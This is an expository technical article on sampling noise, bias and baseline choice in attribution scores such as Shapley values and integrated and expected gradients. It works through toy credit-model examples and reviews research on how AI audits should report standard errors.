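# Sampling uncertainty in attribution scores and how AI audits should report it

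## Attribution scores and the places where chance enters them

An attribution score measures how much one input feature or internal component contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In a credit model, for example, the scores might divide the predicted probability of default, or its distance from a reference value, among income, savings and loan duration. In a language model, the scored parts are often internal, such as the connections between layers. The two best-known scores for input features are Shapley values, which divide the output among the features by a rule from game theory, and integrated gradients, which add up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path. Computing scores exactly often takes too much computation, so the programs that produce them (explainers) estimate them from random samples. Two runs of the same explainer on the same model and input can therefore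 give different scores, and sometimes a different ranking of the features.

This is a problem for auditors, the people inside or outside a company who check whether an AI system behaves as its owner or the law requires. They use attribution scores as evidence for quite different claims. One is that a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, hardly affects a model's decisions. To support this claim, an auditor scores the attribute for many applicants and checks whether the scores are close to zero.

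Another claim is that certain features were the main reasons one person was refused. To support it, the auditor ranks that applicant's features and reports the top few. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and describe accurately the factors it actually scored. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top features can change between runs of the explainer. In its example, a neural network trained on German lending data confidently turns down an applicant. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same model and applicant, ranks savings, checking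 account status and credit history highest.

The remaining kind of claim, from AI safety, is that a component drives an unsafe behaviour, such as compliance with a dangerous request. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, run the model on a prompt, then run it again with the component's activity replaced by its activity on an altered prompt. The component's score is the change this intervention causes in the output. Their tasks are harmless, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, but the score would be calculated the same way for an unsafe behaviour.

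### Shapley values

A coalition is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. Write v(S) for the model's output when coalition S is present. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), its marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is the average of that change over all the orders in which one could add the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who gave the SHAP method its name, write it as a sum over coalitions. For d features, which together make up the set N:

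$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Most models cannot handle an input with missing features, so the explainer has to fill in values for them. It usually takes these from background data, a set of reference rows that often comes from the training set. Then v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take their values from a background row. A simpler option is to use one fixed reference input, called a baseline.

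A toy lender's credit score is the lower of an applicant's income rating and savings rating. The applicant has an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3, and both baseline ratings are 0. If income changes from the baseline to the applicant's rating first, the score stays at 0 because savings are still at 0, and changing savings then raises it to 1. If savings change first, the score stays at 0 until income changes and raises it to 1. Each rating contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

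### Integrated and expected gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function and the same numbers to compare Shapley values with their own method, integrated gradients. It starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

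The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Income is the lower rating along the toy lender's whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so only income moves the credit score. Income therefore gets 1 and savings get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

A single baseline can be hard to defend. With a black image as the baseline, for instance, black pixels can never earn any credit. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data D, and call the result expected gradients:

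$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In this form, the score can be estimated by drawing a baseline and a point α on the path, evaluating the bracket, repeating, and taking the mean. Suppose the toy lender has two background rows, (0, 0) and (2, 0). From (2, 0), integrated gradients are −0.5 for income and 1.5 for savings. The income value is negative because the applicant earns less than that reference person. Averaged over both rows, the expected gradient is 0.25 for income and 0.75 for savings, but a single random draw for income can only be 1, 0 or −1.

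### When the exact score is within reach

The target quantity is the exact score that a stated method would return with unlimited computation for a stated model, output and baseline. For income in the toy lender, the target is 0.5 under Shapley values with the zero baseline. Running an explainer produces an estimate, which is guaranteed to equal the target only if the explainer computes the whole sum.

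Computing Shapley values in full means summing over 2^d coalitions, where d is the number of features. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions and thirty make about a billion, and each coalition needs one model call per background row. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases from a ten-feature credit dataset. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, that required about 920 million filled-in inputs. Going through feature orders also takes many model calls when inputs are large. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order takes 10,000 model calls for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

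Some models don't need sampling. With few features, an explainer can enumerate every combination, which the documentation of the SHAP software library recommends for fewer than about 15 features. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give an exact formula that multiplies the feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For ensembles of decision trees, which are widely used in credit scoring, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents an algorithm called Tree SHAP. Its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the tree depth, while that of direct computation grows with TLM·2^M for M features. For 500 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each and 30 features, Tree SHAP takes about a million steps and direct computation about a million billion, ignoring constant factors.

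Neural networks offer no such shortcut in general. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations and even for logistic regression. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves further hardness results for neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, but the computation stays tractable for tree ensembles that output a number.

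The phrase "exact SHAP values" in an audit doesn't identify which quantity was computed, because the values depend on how the explainer fills in absent features. Marzouk and colleagues show that for a single decision tree, exact values can be computed in polynomial time if the explainer fills absent features from the data without regard to the present ones. If it has to fill them with values that are likely given the present ones, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

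### Noise and bias in one small example

If the toy lender's explainer picks one of the two orders at random each time instead of enumerating both, income's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its mean is 0.5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Every draw is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.5. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. With 100 draws, the estimate has a variance of 0.0025 and a standard error (its standard deviation over repeated sampling) of 0.05. Halving the standard error requires 400 draws.

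Suppose savings joins first in 56 of the 100 draws in one run, so the estimate for income is 0.56. The auditor does not know the true variance but can estimate it from the same draws as 0.56 × 0.44, which again gives a standard error of about 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.46 to 0.66. The 95% means that over many runs, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the target. This interval contains the target, 0.5, and the estimate differs from it only because of sampling noise.

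Bias is a different kind of error. Suppose a programming mistake makes savings join first in three orders out of four. The estimates centre on 0.75, and the difference of 0.25 from the target is the bias. With 10,000 draws, the interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.76, which is narrow but far from the target.

Bias can also arise without a programming mistake. Some explainers fit a simpler stand-in model to the sampled coalitions and return the stand-in's Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that if the stand-in cannot match the real model, the estimate may miss the target even with an unlimited number of model calls, unless the method adds a correction. Noise can also turn into bias when a feature's overall importance is summarized, as it commonly is, by the mean of its absolute scores. Suppose a feature's true score is zero for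 everyone, and each estimate has bell-shaped noise with a standard error of 0.05. The mean absolute score then settles at about 0.04, however many people the auditor includes. This is a problem for an auditor trying to show that a protected attribute has almost no effect.

### Four layers of variation

The innermost layer of uncertainty comes from the explainer's own random draws of feature orders, coalitions, or points on a path. More computation is enough to shrink it.

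The sample of background data also introduces chance. A lender may hold 45,000 training rows while the explainer uses 100, the number Hwang and colleagues chose because the official SHAP tutorials widely use it. A different 100 rows would give a different v(S) for nearly every coalition. In Hwang and colleagues' ten-feature dataset, the budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every subset, so the remaining noise comes from the background rows. Attribution scores for tree ensembles can also depend on this sample. The SHAP documentation requires background data for the version of its tree explainer that fills in absent features independently, and suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. Expected gradients combines background sampling with the explainer's own sampling, because each draw picks both a background row and a path point.

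The sample of inputs is another source of chance. An overall score is an average over a population, and the auditor sees only part of it. For components, Méloux and colleagues define the target as the mean score over all prompts (and altered prompts) that represent a behaviour, and the estimate as the mean over a finite dataset. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the circuit, the small set of components that supposedly carries out a task, changes with a fresh batch of prompts from the same distribution, and also with rephrasing. A larger sample does not reduce every error, however. If an explainer uses the same 100 background rows for every applicant, the error from those rows is common to all the scores, and adding applicants does not average it away.

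The outermost layer is retraining. A model trained again, with another random seed or another sample of data, can be just as accurate and have different scores. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the distinction that matters: repeating the computation on one given model measures the uncertainty for that model, and anyone who wants to cover the training process has to compute the explanation on several fits. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, do this with k refits and estimate the variance of the average score as

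$$\left(\frac{1}{k}+c\right)\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(\hat\phi_j-\bar\phi\bigr)^2$$

where φ̂ⱼ is the score from refit j and φ̄ is the average. If every refit had fresh data, c would be zero. In practice refits share rows, and so resemble each other more than independent models would. A standard correction sets c to the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. With 15 refits and an 80/20 split, this makes the variance 4.75 times larger and the interval about 2.2 times wider. Without the correction, the intervals in Golchian and Wright's simulations generally missed the target too often. Gaps in the data make things worse: filling each gap with a single guess, they found, leads to underestimated variance.

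When the layers are independent, their variances add, so the largest one dominates. Suppose explainer noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and retraining noise has one of 0.12, for a combined standard deviation of 0.13. Unlimited computing on the explainer would only reduce that to 0.12. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) includes a worked example that plots a model's average prediction against one feature. There too, most of the uncertainty came from the model and little from the estimation.

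### Choices that change the question

The toy lender's income rating scored 0.5 under Shapley values and 1 under integrated gradients, though neither calculation involved chance. The two methods have different targets, so more draws would not make their scores agree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices that determine the target, including what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, and which path to follow. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Including that spread in a confidence interval would be a mistake.

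The choice of baseline can also change which reason comes first. The CFPB commentary accepts at least two methods of picking reasons for a refusal. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 40 points for income and 35 for credit history. If those who just passed average 60 and 50, the shortfalls are 20 and 15, so income is the first reason. If all applicants average 45 and 48, the shortfalls are 5 and 13, so credit history comes first, and each ranking is correct for the group it uses as a baseline.

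The choice of background data can add noise or change the target, which causes a good deal of confusion. If the target refers to the whole training set, drawing 100 of its rows at random adds noise. Choosing a different population changes the target, and so does compressing the training set into a few cluster centres, a popular way to get steadier scores. Hwang and colleagues found that this compression reduces the variation between runs, but the resulting scores can be far from those for the full training data.

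### Which layers count for which claim

For a claim about one decision by one fixed model, such as why it refused a loan, the relevant sources of uncertainty are the explainer's random draws and the background sample. The claim concerns a single applicant, so it involves no sampling of inputs. Variation from retraining is also irrelevant, because another model's scores don't explain why this one refused the loan.

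A claim about a model's behaviour in general must also account for uncertainty from the sampling of inputs. "Sex hardly affects decisions" covers applicants the auditor never scored, and "this component drives the behaviour" covers prompts nobody has written yet. Rerunning the explainer with new seeds on the same 500 applicants or prompts gives no information about the rest.

Retraining also counts as a source of chance when a claim extends beyond the current model. A lender that refits its model every quarter and wants one audit to cover the year is making a claim about its training process, and so is a researcher who concludes that income matters for default in the world at large. A safety team that examines one released language model can leave retraining out, as long as it does not claim that the next version works the same way.

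## Noise from sampled baselines and path points

In a single draw of expected gradients for the toy lender, the explainer might pick the background row (2, 0) and the position 0.8. The point 80% of the way from (2, 0) to the applicant's (1, 3) is (1.2, 2.4). Income is the lower rating there, so the credit score's gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. The explainer multiplies each gradient by the applicant's rating minus the baseline's, which is 1 − 2 = −1 for income and 3 − 0 = 3 for savings. The draw therefore adds −1 to the running total for income and 0 to the total for savings. After many draws, the explainer divides each total by the number of draws.

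Income's target is 0.25, so a single draw of −1 is nearly useless. Erion and colleagues take one draw per input when they use the scores in training a network, because the errors average out over many training examples. For the example images in their paper, they averaged 100 draws. An auditor explaining one refusal has to get all the precision from draws for that applicant.

### The variance of expected gradients

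Write g(b, α) for the contribution from baseline b and position α. Averaging g over every position on one baseline's path gives that baseline's integrated gradient, and averaging again over all baselines gives the target. A draw can therefore miss the target because its baseline is unusual or because its point on the path is. Let σ_b² be the variance of the integrated gradient from one baseline to another, and σ_p² the variance of g along a path, averaged over baselines. The error from the path point averages zero whatever the baseline, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the explainer draws B baselines and m independent points for each, it averages the baseline error over B values and the path error over Bm:

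$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i\bigr)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{Bm}$$

For income in the toy lender, the integrated gradient is 1 from the baseline (0, 0) and −0.5 from the baseline (2, 0), so the variance between baselines, σ_b², is 0.5625. Every point on the path from (0, 0) contributes 1, so the variance along that path is 0. On the path from (2, 0), half the points contribute 0 and half contribute −1, so the variance is 0.25. The average variance along a path, σ_p², is therefore 0.125. The choice of baseline accounts for 82% of the variance of a single draw.

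### How to spend 200 gradients

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 between baselines and 0.30 along the path, and the auditor can run 200 gradient evaluations. With 200 baselines and one point each, the variance is 0.04/200 + 0.09/200 = 0.00065, and the standard error is about 0.0255. With 10 baselines and 20 points each, the variance is 0.04/10 + 0.09/200 = 0.00445, and the standard error is about 0.067. About 29 baselines with one point each would give the same standard error. Unlimited points on the same 10 paths would only reduce it to 0.063.

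For a fixed budget, Bm is fixed, so the path term is the same however the auditor splits the budget between baselines and path points. Only the baseline term changes, and it is smallest when every gradient uses a fresh baseline.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, likewise note that standard expected gradients do well with one path point per baseline. Their own variant needs more, because it bends the path to follow known causal links between features and approximates the path's slope from neighbouring points. Too few points distort that slope, and the variance formula does not include the resulting bias. On their synthetic benchmark, the version with several baselines did worse than the single-baseline version given the same amount of computation.

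Using several points per baseline also makes it easy to compute the wrong standard error. An auditor who treats the 200 gradients from 10 baselines as independent gets about 0.025, when the correct figure is 0.067. To get the correct figure, the auditor averages the gradients for each baseline, takes the standard deviation of the 10 averages, and divides it by √10. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026), a study of how banks can explain changes in their loss forecasts, recommends that users of expected gradients fix the random seed and report standard errors. Fixing the seed makes the score reproducible but does not make it more precise.

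A small pool of background rows causes a similar problem. Suppose the explainer makes 10,000 draws, all with baselines from the same 100 rows. The standard error calculated from the draws is about 0.004. But if the target is defined over the full training data, the average over the 100 rows will be off by about 0.20/√100 = 0.02, and more draws from those rows won't reduce that error.

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, found unstable scores of this kind with language models. They adapted two models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer four-option medical questions with a lower and an upper probability for each answer, and used expected gradients to find the words that drive the gap between the two. For the larger model, token rankings from 1,024 draws with a pool of 1,024 reference prompts failed their stability checks. Rankings from the average of three such runs, each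 with its own pool, passed. Averaging also tripled the number of draws, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra prompts.

### Random, evenly spaced and stratified points

Ordinary integrated gradients has one baseline, and programs usually approximate the integral with evenly spaced path points instead of random ones. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) shows why this works better on smooth models by bounding the error of a sum that takes the gradient at the start of each step. Each step adds an error of at most about half the gradient's rate of change times the squared step length. With m equal steps, each error is proportional to 1/m², so the total falls as 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random points.

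A compromise is to cut the path into m equal slices and draw one random point in each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose a feature's contribution at position α is α², so that the exact score is 1/3. The typical errors are then:

| Placement of points | 20 points | 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Evenly spaced, at the end of each slice | 0.025 | 0.006 |
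| One random point per slice | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| Evenly spaced, in the middle of each slice | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

Evenly spaced points introduce bias instead of noise. A rerun uses the same points and returns the same score, so agreement between reruns doesn't measure the error. To check for it, an auditor has to change the number of points and see whether the score changes. Stratified points are still random and unbiased, so repeated runs do show their error.

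Stratifying also changes the budget advice slightly. If the gradient changes linearly along each path, the path term shrinks to σ_p²/(Bm³). In the example with 200 gradients, the standard error is about 0.023 with 100 baselines and two stratified points each, slightly lower than with 200 baselines and one random point each. Paired draws and control variates can also lower the standard error.

### Networks with kinks

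These rates assume that the gradient changes smoothly, but many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly after it. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The gradient of the toy lender's score jumps wherever the two ratings are equal.

On the path from (2, 0), income contributes 0 for the first half and −1 for the second. Five evenly spaced points, at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, give −0.6 instead of −0.5. Twenty-five give −0.52. The error still falls as 1/m, because only the slice that contains the kink can be wrong. But the middle-of-slice and stratified rules lose their advantage, because their errors also fall as 1/m. When a path crosses many more kinks than it has points, evenly spaced points may do no better than random ones.

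The number of path points needed depends on the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scores routes through an image classifier. Its lists of top routes at 64 steps overlapped with those at 512 steps by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. Scores for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models settled at around 500 steps, while those for a Qwen model varied more, so the paper used 1,000 for it. A default of 50 or 100 steps taken from another model is therefore poor evidence that the integral has converged.

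Sampling more path points doesn't help with models whose output jumps. Mei and Lin point out that risk models often sort balances and loan attributes into buckets. The output is flat inside a bucket, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the forecast changes between buckets. An applicant's income could therefore decide the outcome and still get a score of zero.

### The completeness check

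Checking completeness catches this last failure. Completeness is the rule that integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′). For expected gradients, the average output over the baselines replaces f(x′). The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the scores and that difference. In the bucket example, the scores sum to zero although the output has changed, and the gap does not shrink as the auditor adds path points. A gap that shrinks with more points suggests ordinary integration error.

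In the toy lender, five points on the path from (2, 0) give −0.6 for income and 1.2 for savings. These sum to 0.6, but the credit score rises by 1, so the completeness check correctly fails. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth models and evenly spaced points, the completeness error equals the integration error of the summed integral. The check therefore misses errors that cancel across features, such as +0.2 in one feature's score and −0.2 in another's.

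Baseline noise can produce this pattern even when the explainer integrates every path perfectly. Suppose the explainer draws 10 baselines for the toy lender and 7 of them are (0, 0). Income then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, and savings scores 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The scores sum to 1, which is exactly the difference in output, but the targets are 0.25 for income and 0.75 for savings. The explainer draws (0, 0) at least 7 times in about 17% of runs, and in all of these the scores pass the completeness check but wrongly rank income above savings as the main reason.

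A failed check can also be harmless, because with one random point per baseline, the sum of the scores is a noisy estimate. For the toy lender with 200 draws, the sum has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of that size is normal. An auditor should compare the gap with this standard error, not only with a fixed percentage.

Achara and colleagues compared rankings, sums and values from runs with different numbers of draws on four synthetic medical cases. With training prompts as references, the token rankings were almost identical, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the median completeness error was 0.065, above their limit of 0.01, and the full sets of scores differed by 16% in relative size, above the limit of 10%. So the rankings might support a claim about which words mattered most, but the scores did not yet support a claim about how much they mattered.

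The researchers also checked the completeness error for each reference separately, because averaging first can cancel errors with opposite signs. In one case, adding a decisive test result to the prompt lowered the model's uncertainty measure by 0.479. To compare the two prompts, the researchers had to lengthen the one without the result to match the other, and the difference became a rise of 0.003. The scores summed to almost exactly 0.003, so the check passed, but the researchers had wanted to explain the drop of 0.479.

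Two other studies checked stability as well as completeness. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, attribution maps barely changed beyond 4 steps, though the completeness error at 4 steps still varied considerably between targets. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) allows a completeness error of 5% and also requires each score to change by no more than about 5% when the number of steps increases. For one of its models, the share of materials within the completeness limit rose from 96.4% at 256 steps to 99.2% at 512. For an audit that relies on individual scores, such a per-score test is a better guide than completeness, though it does not cover baseline noise.

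### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, propose a different source of baselines. They start with one baseline x′ and draw further baselines from the line between it and the input. A random position s gives the baseline x′ + s(x − x′), and the score is the average integrated gradient over all such baselines. Done literally, this takes a whole path integral for each sampled baseline. Their main theorem gets rid of the sampling:

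$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here G(α) is the probability that the baseline's random position s is at most α. A path starting at s covers the original path from s to 1, so its integrated gradient is the part of the original integral over that stretch. The gradient at α is included only if s is at most α, so its average weight is G(α). If s is uniform, this weight is α, so gradients near the starting baseline get almost no weight and those near the input get almost full weight.

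An explainer can now compute a single weighted sum over m evenly spaced points. For smooth models, its error falls as 1/m, whereas the error from sampling m baselines falls as 1/√m. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on an S-shaped function of three variables, where the weighted sum came orders of magnitude closer to a high-precision answer than sampling did with the same number of gradients. Both methods estimate the same score, so the weighted sum saves computation for anyone who wants that score. The faster rate is no reason to switch from ordinary integrated gradients, which already have it.

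The paper also claims that the method cuts the variance of attribution scores to a third. Kamalov and colleagues derive this by treating the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus white noise, meaning random fluctuations that are independent from one position to the next. The weights multiply the variance by the integral of G², which is 1/3 for G(α) = α. They then tested three functions of three variables (a plain sum, a quadratic and the S-shaped one) in 1,000 trials, adding independent noise from a bell-shaped distribution to each gradient. The variance for the plain sum fell from 0.0099 to 0.0033, and the ratio of the new variance to the old was between 0.33 and 0.34 for all three functions.

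Those experiments confirm the algebra, but a smaller variance is of little use if the score shrinks too. For a plain sum, the gradient is constant and the weight α averages one half, so the method halves the score. The standard deviation falls only to √(1/3), or 58%, of its old value, so the noise rises by about 15% relative to the score. Dividing every ordinary integrated gradient by two would cut the variance to a quarter without reducing the noise relative to the score.

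The method does better when the gradient grows towards the input. If the gradient is proportional to α, the new score is two thirds of the old one, and noise relative to the score falls by about 13%. In general, the method reduces relative noise only if the new score is more than 58% of the old one.

Even then, the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output along the path, rather than minus its output at the starting baseline. On the toy lender's path from (0, 0), income's score drops from 1 to 0.5. This could mislead auditors who have set a tolerance, the largest effect they agreed in advance to treat as negligible. With a tolerance of 0.05, a score of 0.08 for applicants' sex fails under ordinary integrated gradients. If the gradient is constant, the new method halves that score to 0.04, which passes even though the model has not changed.

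The theorem's noise model also treats the roughness of the gradient along the path as a random draw that could be repeated. But for a fixed network, input and baseline, the gradient at each position is a fixed number. Rerunning either method with the same evenly spaced points gives the same answer, so there is no rerun variance to reduce. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that gradients along the straight path in image classifiers tend to be correlated, which is why their unwanted parts do not cancel. If the noise were independent at every point, tripling the number of points would also cut the variance to a third, without changing the target.

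### Adding noise to the input, or changing the path

SmoothGrad, an older method for getting cleaner attribution maps, adds random noise to the input many times, computes the scores for each noisy copy, and averages them. As with baselines, averaging over N independent copies shrinks the variance from this noise as 1/N. If each copy also gets its own baseline and path point, the spread of the N results gives a standard error that covers the input noise, the baselines and the path points. If all copies share the same 10 baselines, the error from those baselines remains in the average, and the spread between copies does not reflect it.

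The amount of added noise helps define the quantity being estimated. Suppose a model squares its only feature, and the applicant's value and the baseline are both 0. The integrated gradient is then exactly 0. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to the applicant's value, the average over many noisy copies approaches 0.3² = 0.09. Using more copies makes the estimate of 0.09 more precise but does not return it to 0. The audit should therefore state the noise level next to the baseline. Some software offers added noise as an option within expected gradients, and Achara and colleagues turned that option off.

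Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how well SmoothGrad's maps match regions that people had marked as relevant, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised the score from 0.655 to 0.773 for a classifier of everyday photographs, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 for a model that detects eye disease in retinal images. Smoothing can evidently make a map worse, and these scores do not measure precision.

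Guided Integrated Gradients changes the path from the baseline to the input. A straight path can pass through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, which build up in the scores. The guided path moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients at each step, typically the lowest 10%, towards the input. The scores still satisfy completeness. Its developers tested the method on paths that ran from an image through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's true score for such a round trip is zero. Over 10,000 round trips per network, the straight-line method's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times as large as the guided method's.

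The round-trip test can reveal path effects but not sampling noise. Because the scores depend on the route, a round trip along straight lines can leave non-zero scores even when each line is integrated perfectly. The guided path may still be a better target.

### When the baseline matters more than the noise

The choice of baseline can change scores by much more than their standard errors. According to Sarpong and Commey, common baselines include all zeros, the population mean, random training rows, and references suited to the data, such as a blurred image. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) gives an example with no randomness. The model has two features and outputs x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 when both are at most 1, and 4x₁ + x₂ + 2 when both are above 1. The input is (1.5, 1.5).

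With (0, 0) as the baseline, two thirds of the path lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The integrated gradients are 3 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂. The paper prints 3.5 and 6.5, which do not follow from its function. With (3, 3) as the baseline, the whole path lies in the other region, and the scores are −6 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, so both signs change and x₁ now has the larger effect. The (0, 0) baseline also gives a completeness error of 1, because the output jumps by 1 where the regions meet.

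Akhtar and Jalwana conclude that the baseline should lie in the same linear region as the input, so that the scores reflect the weights the model uses there. That baseline suits questions about how the model behaves near the input. But an auditor who wants to know why an applicant scored lower than a typical approved one needs the approved applicant as the baseline, even if the two lie in different linear regions.

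Achara and colleagues saw an even larger shift in a language model. One synthetic question contained an eight-token clue that distinguished between two plausible answers. The clue received 2.07% of the total size of all token scores when measured against 128 training prompts, and 52.59% when measured against the same question without the clue. Both calculations had passed the numerical checks. The second baseline gives a score of zero to every token that the two prompts share, so it concentrates the scores on what differs. An auditor could truthfully report the clue as minor or as dominant, and a reader could not infer either figure from a narrow confidence interval around the other.

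## Noise from sampled feature orders and coalitions

Ten features have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. An explainer that computes Shapley values as an average over orders therefore usually works with a random sample of them. The simplest method, permutation sampling, shuffles the features and starts with all of them absent. It then adds them one at a time in the shuffled order and records how much each addition changes the output. After M shuffles, a feature's score is the average of its M recorded contributions:

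$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[v(P_m\cup\{i\})-v(P_m)\bigr]$$

P_m is the set of features that come before feature i in shuffle m. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the feature's contribution across shuffles.

### A three-feature game

Suppose a model's output is 0.6 when features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.1 when feature 3 is present. Feature 1 contributes 0.6 if feature 2 is already there and 0 otherwise. Each case covers half the orders, so feature 1's Shapley value is 0.3. Every contribution differs from that value by 0.3, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error after 100 sampled orders is 0.03. Feature 2 has the same figures. Feature 3 contributes 0.1 in every order, so one order gives its exact score.

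The noise comes from interactions between features. If a model only added up separate feature effects, a single order would be enough. Most models combine separate effects with interactions, so the noise can vary between features, and an audit should give a standard error for each feature instead of one for the whole explanation.

The errors of features 1 and 2 are also linked, because whichever comes later in an order gets the whole 0.6. A run that scores feature 1 at 0.33 must score feature 2 at 0.27. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proves that the scores add up to the full change in output after any number of orders, even one. A completeness check therefore always passes, however large this noise is.

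The link between two scores matters when an auditor compares them. After 100 orders, the difference between the scores of features 1 and 2 has a standard error of 0.06, but an auditor who treated the scores as independent would calculate 0.042. Although the two features have equal Shapley values, about 92% of runs with 100 orders rank one above the other.

### Counting the model calls

One order of d features passes through d + 1 coalitions. All orders share the empty and full coalitions, so M orders include at most 2 + M(d − 1) distinct coalitions. With 20 features and 100 orders, the maximum is 1,902.

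Each coalition takes one model call per background row, so with 100 rows the 1,902 coalitions require about 190,000 calls to explain one applicant. Methods that sample coalitions directly also need a model output for every pair of coalition and background row. One such program, documented in Polo Club's *Class KernelSHAP*, stores each of these outputs separately. Running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) suggests timing a run with 100 rows and scaling up from there.

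An explainer can avoid repeated model calls by storing the value of each coalition it visits. Jansma tested this on a simplified climate model with 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide and methane, whose 16,384 coalitions were few enough to compute exactly. The scores divided 141.3 degree-years of warming above 2°C among the factors. With 25 sampled orders, a typical run needed 292 coalitions, and its worst error for any factor was 4.8 degree-years. That was accurate enough to identify carbon dioxide, at 126.8 degree-years, as the main cause, but too coarse for the smaller factors. With 10,000 orders, the worst error fell to 0.25 degree-years, but the runs had typically visited 15,956 coalitions, and computing the remaining 428 would have made the scores exact. An auditor should compare the sampling budget with 2^d, the number of coalitions of d factors, before starting a long run.

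### KernelSHAP

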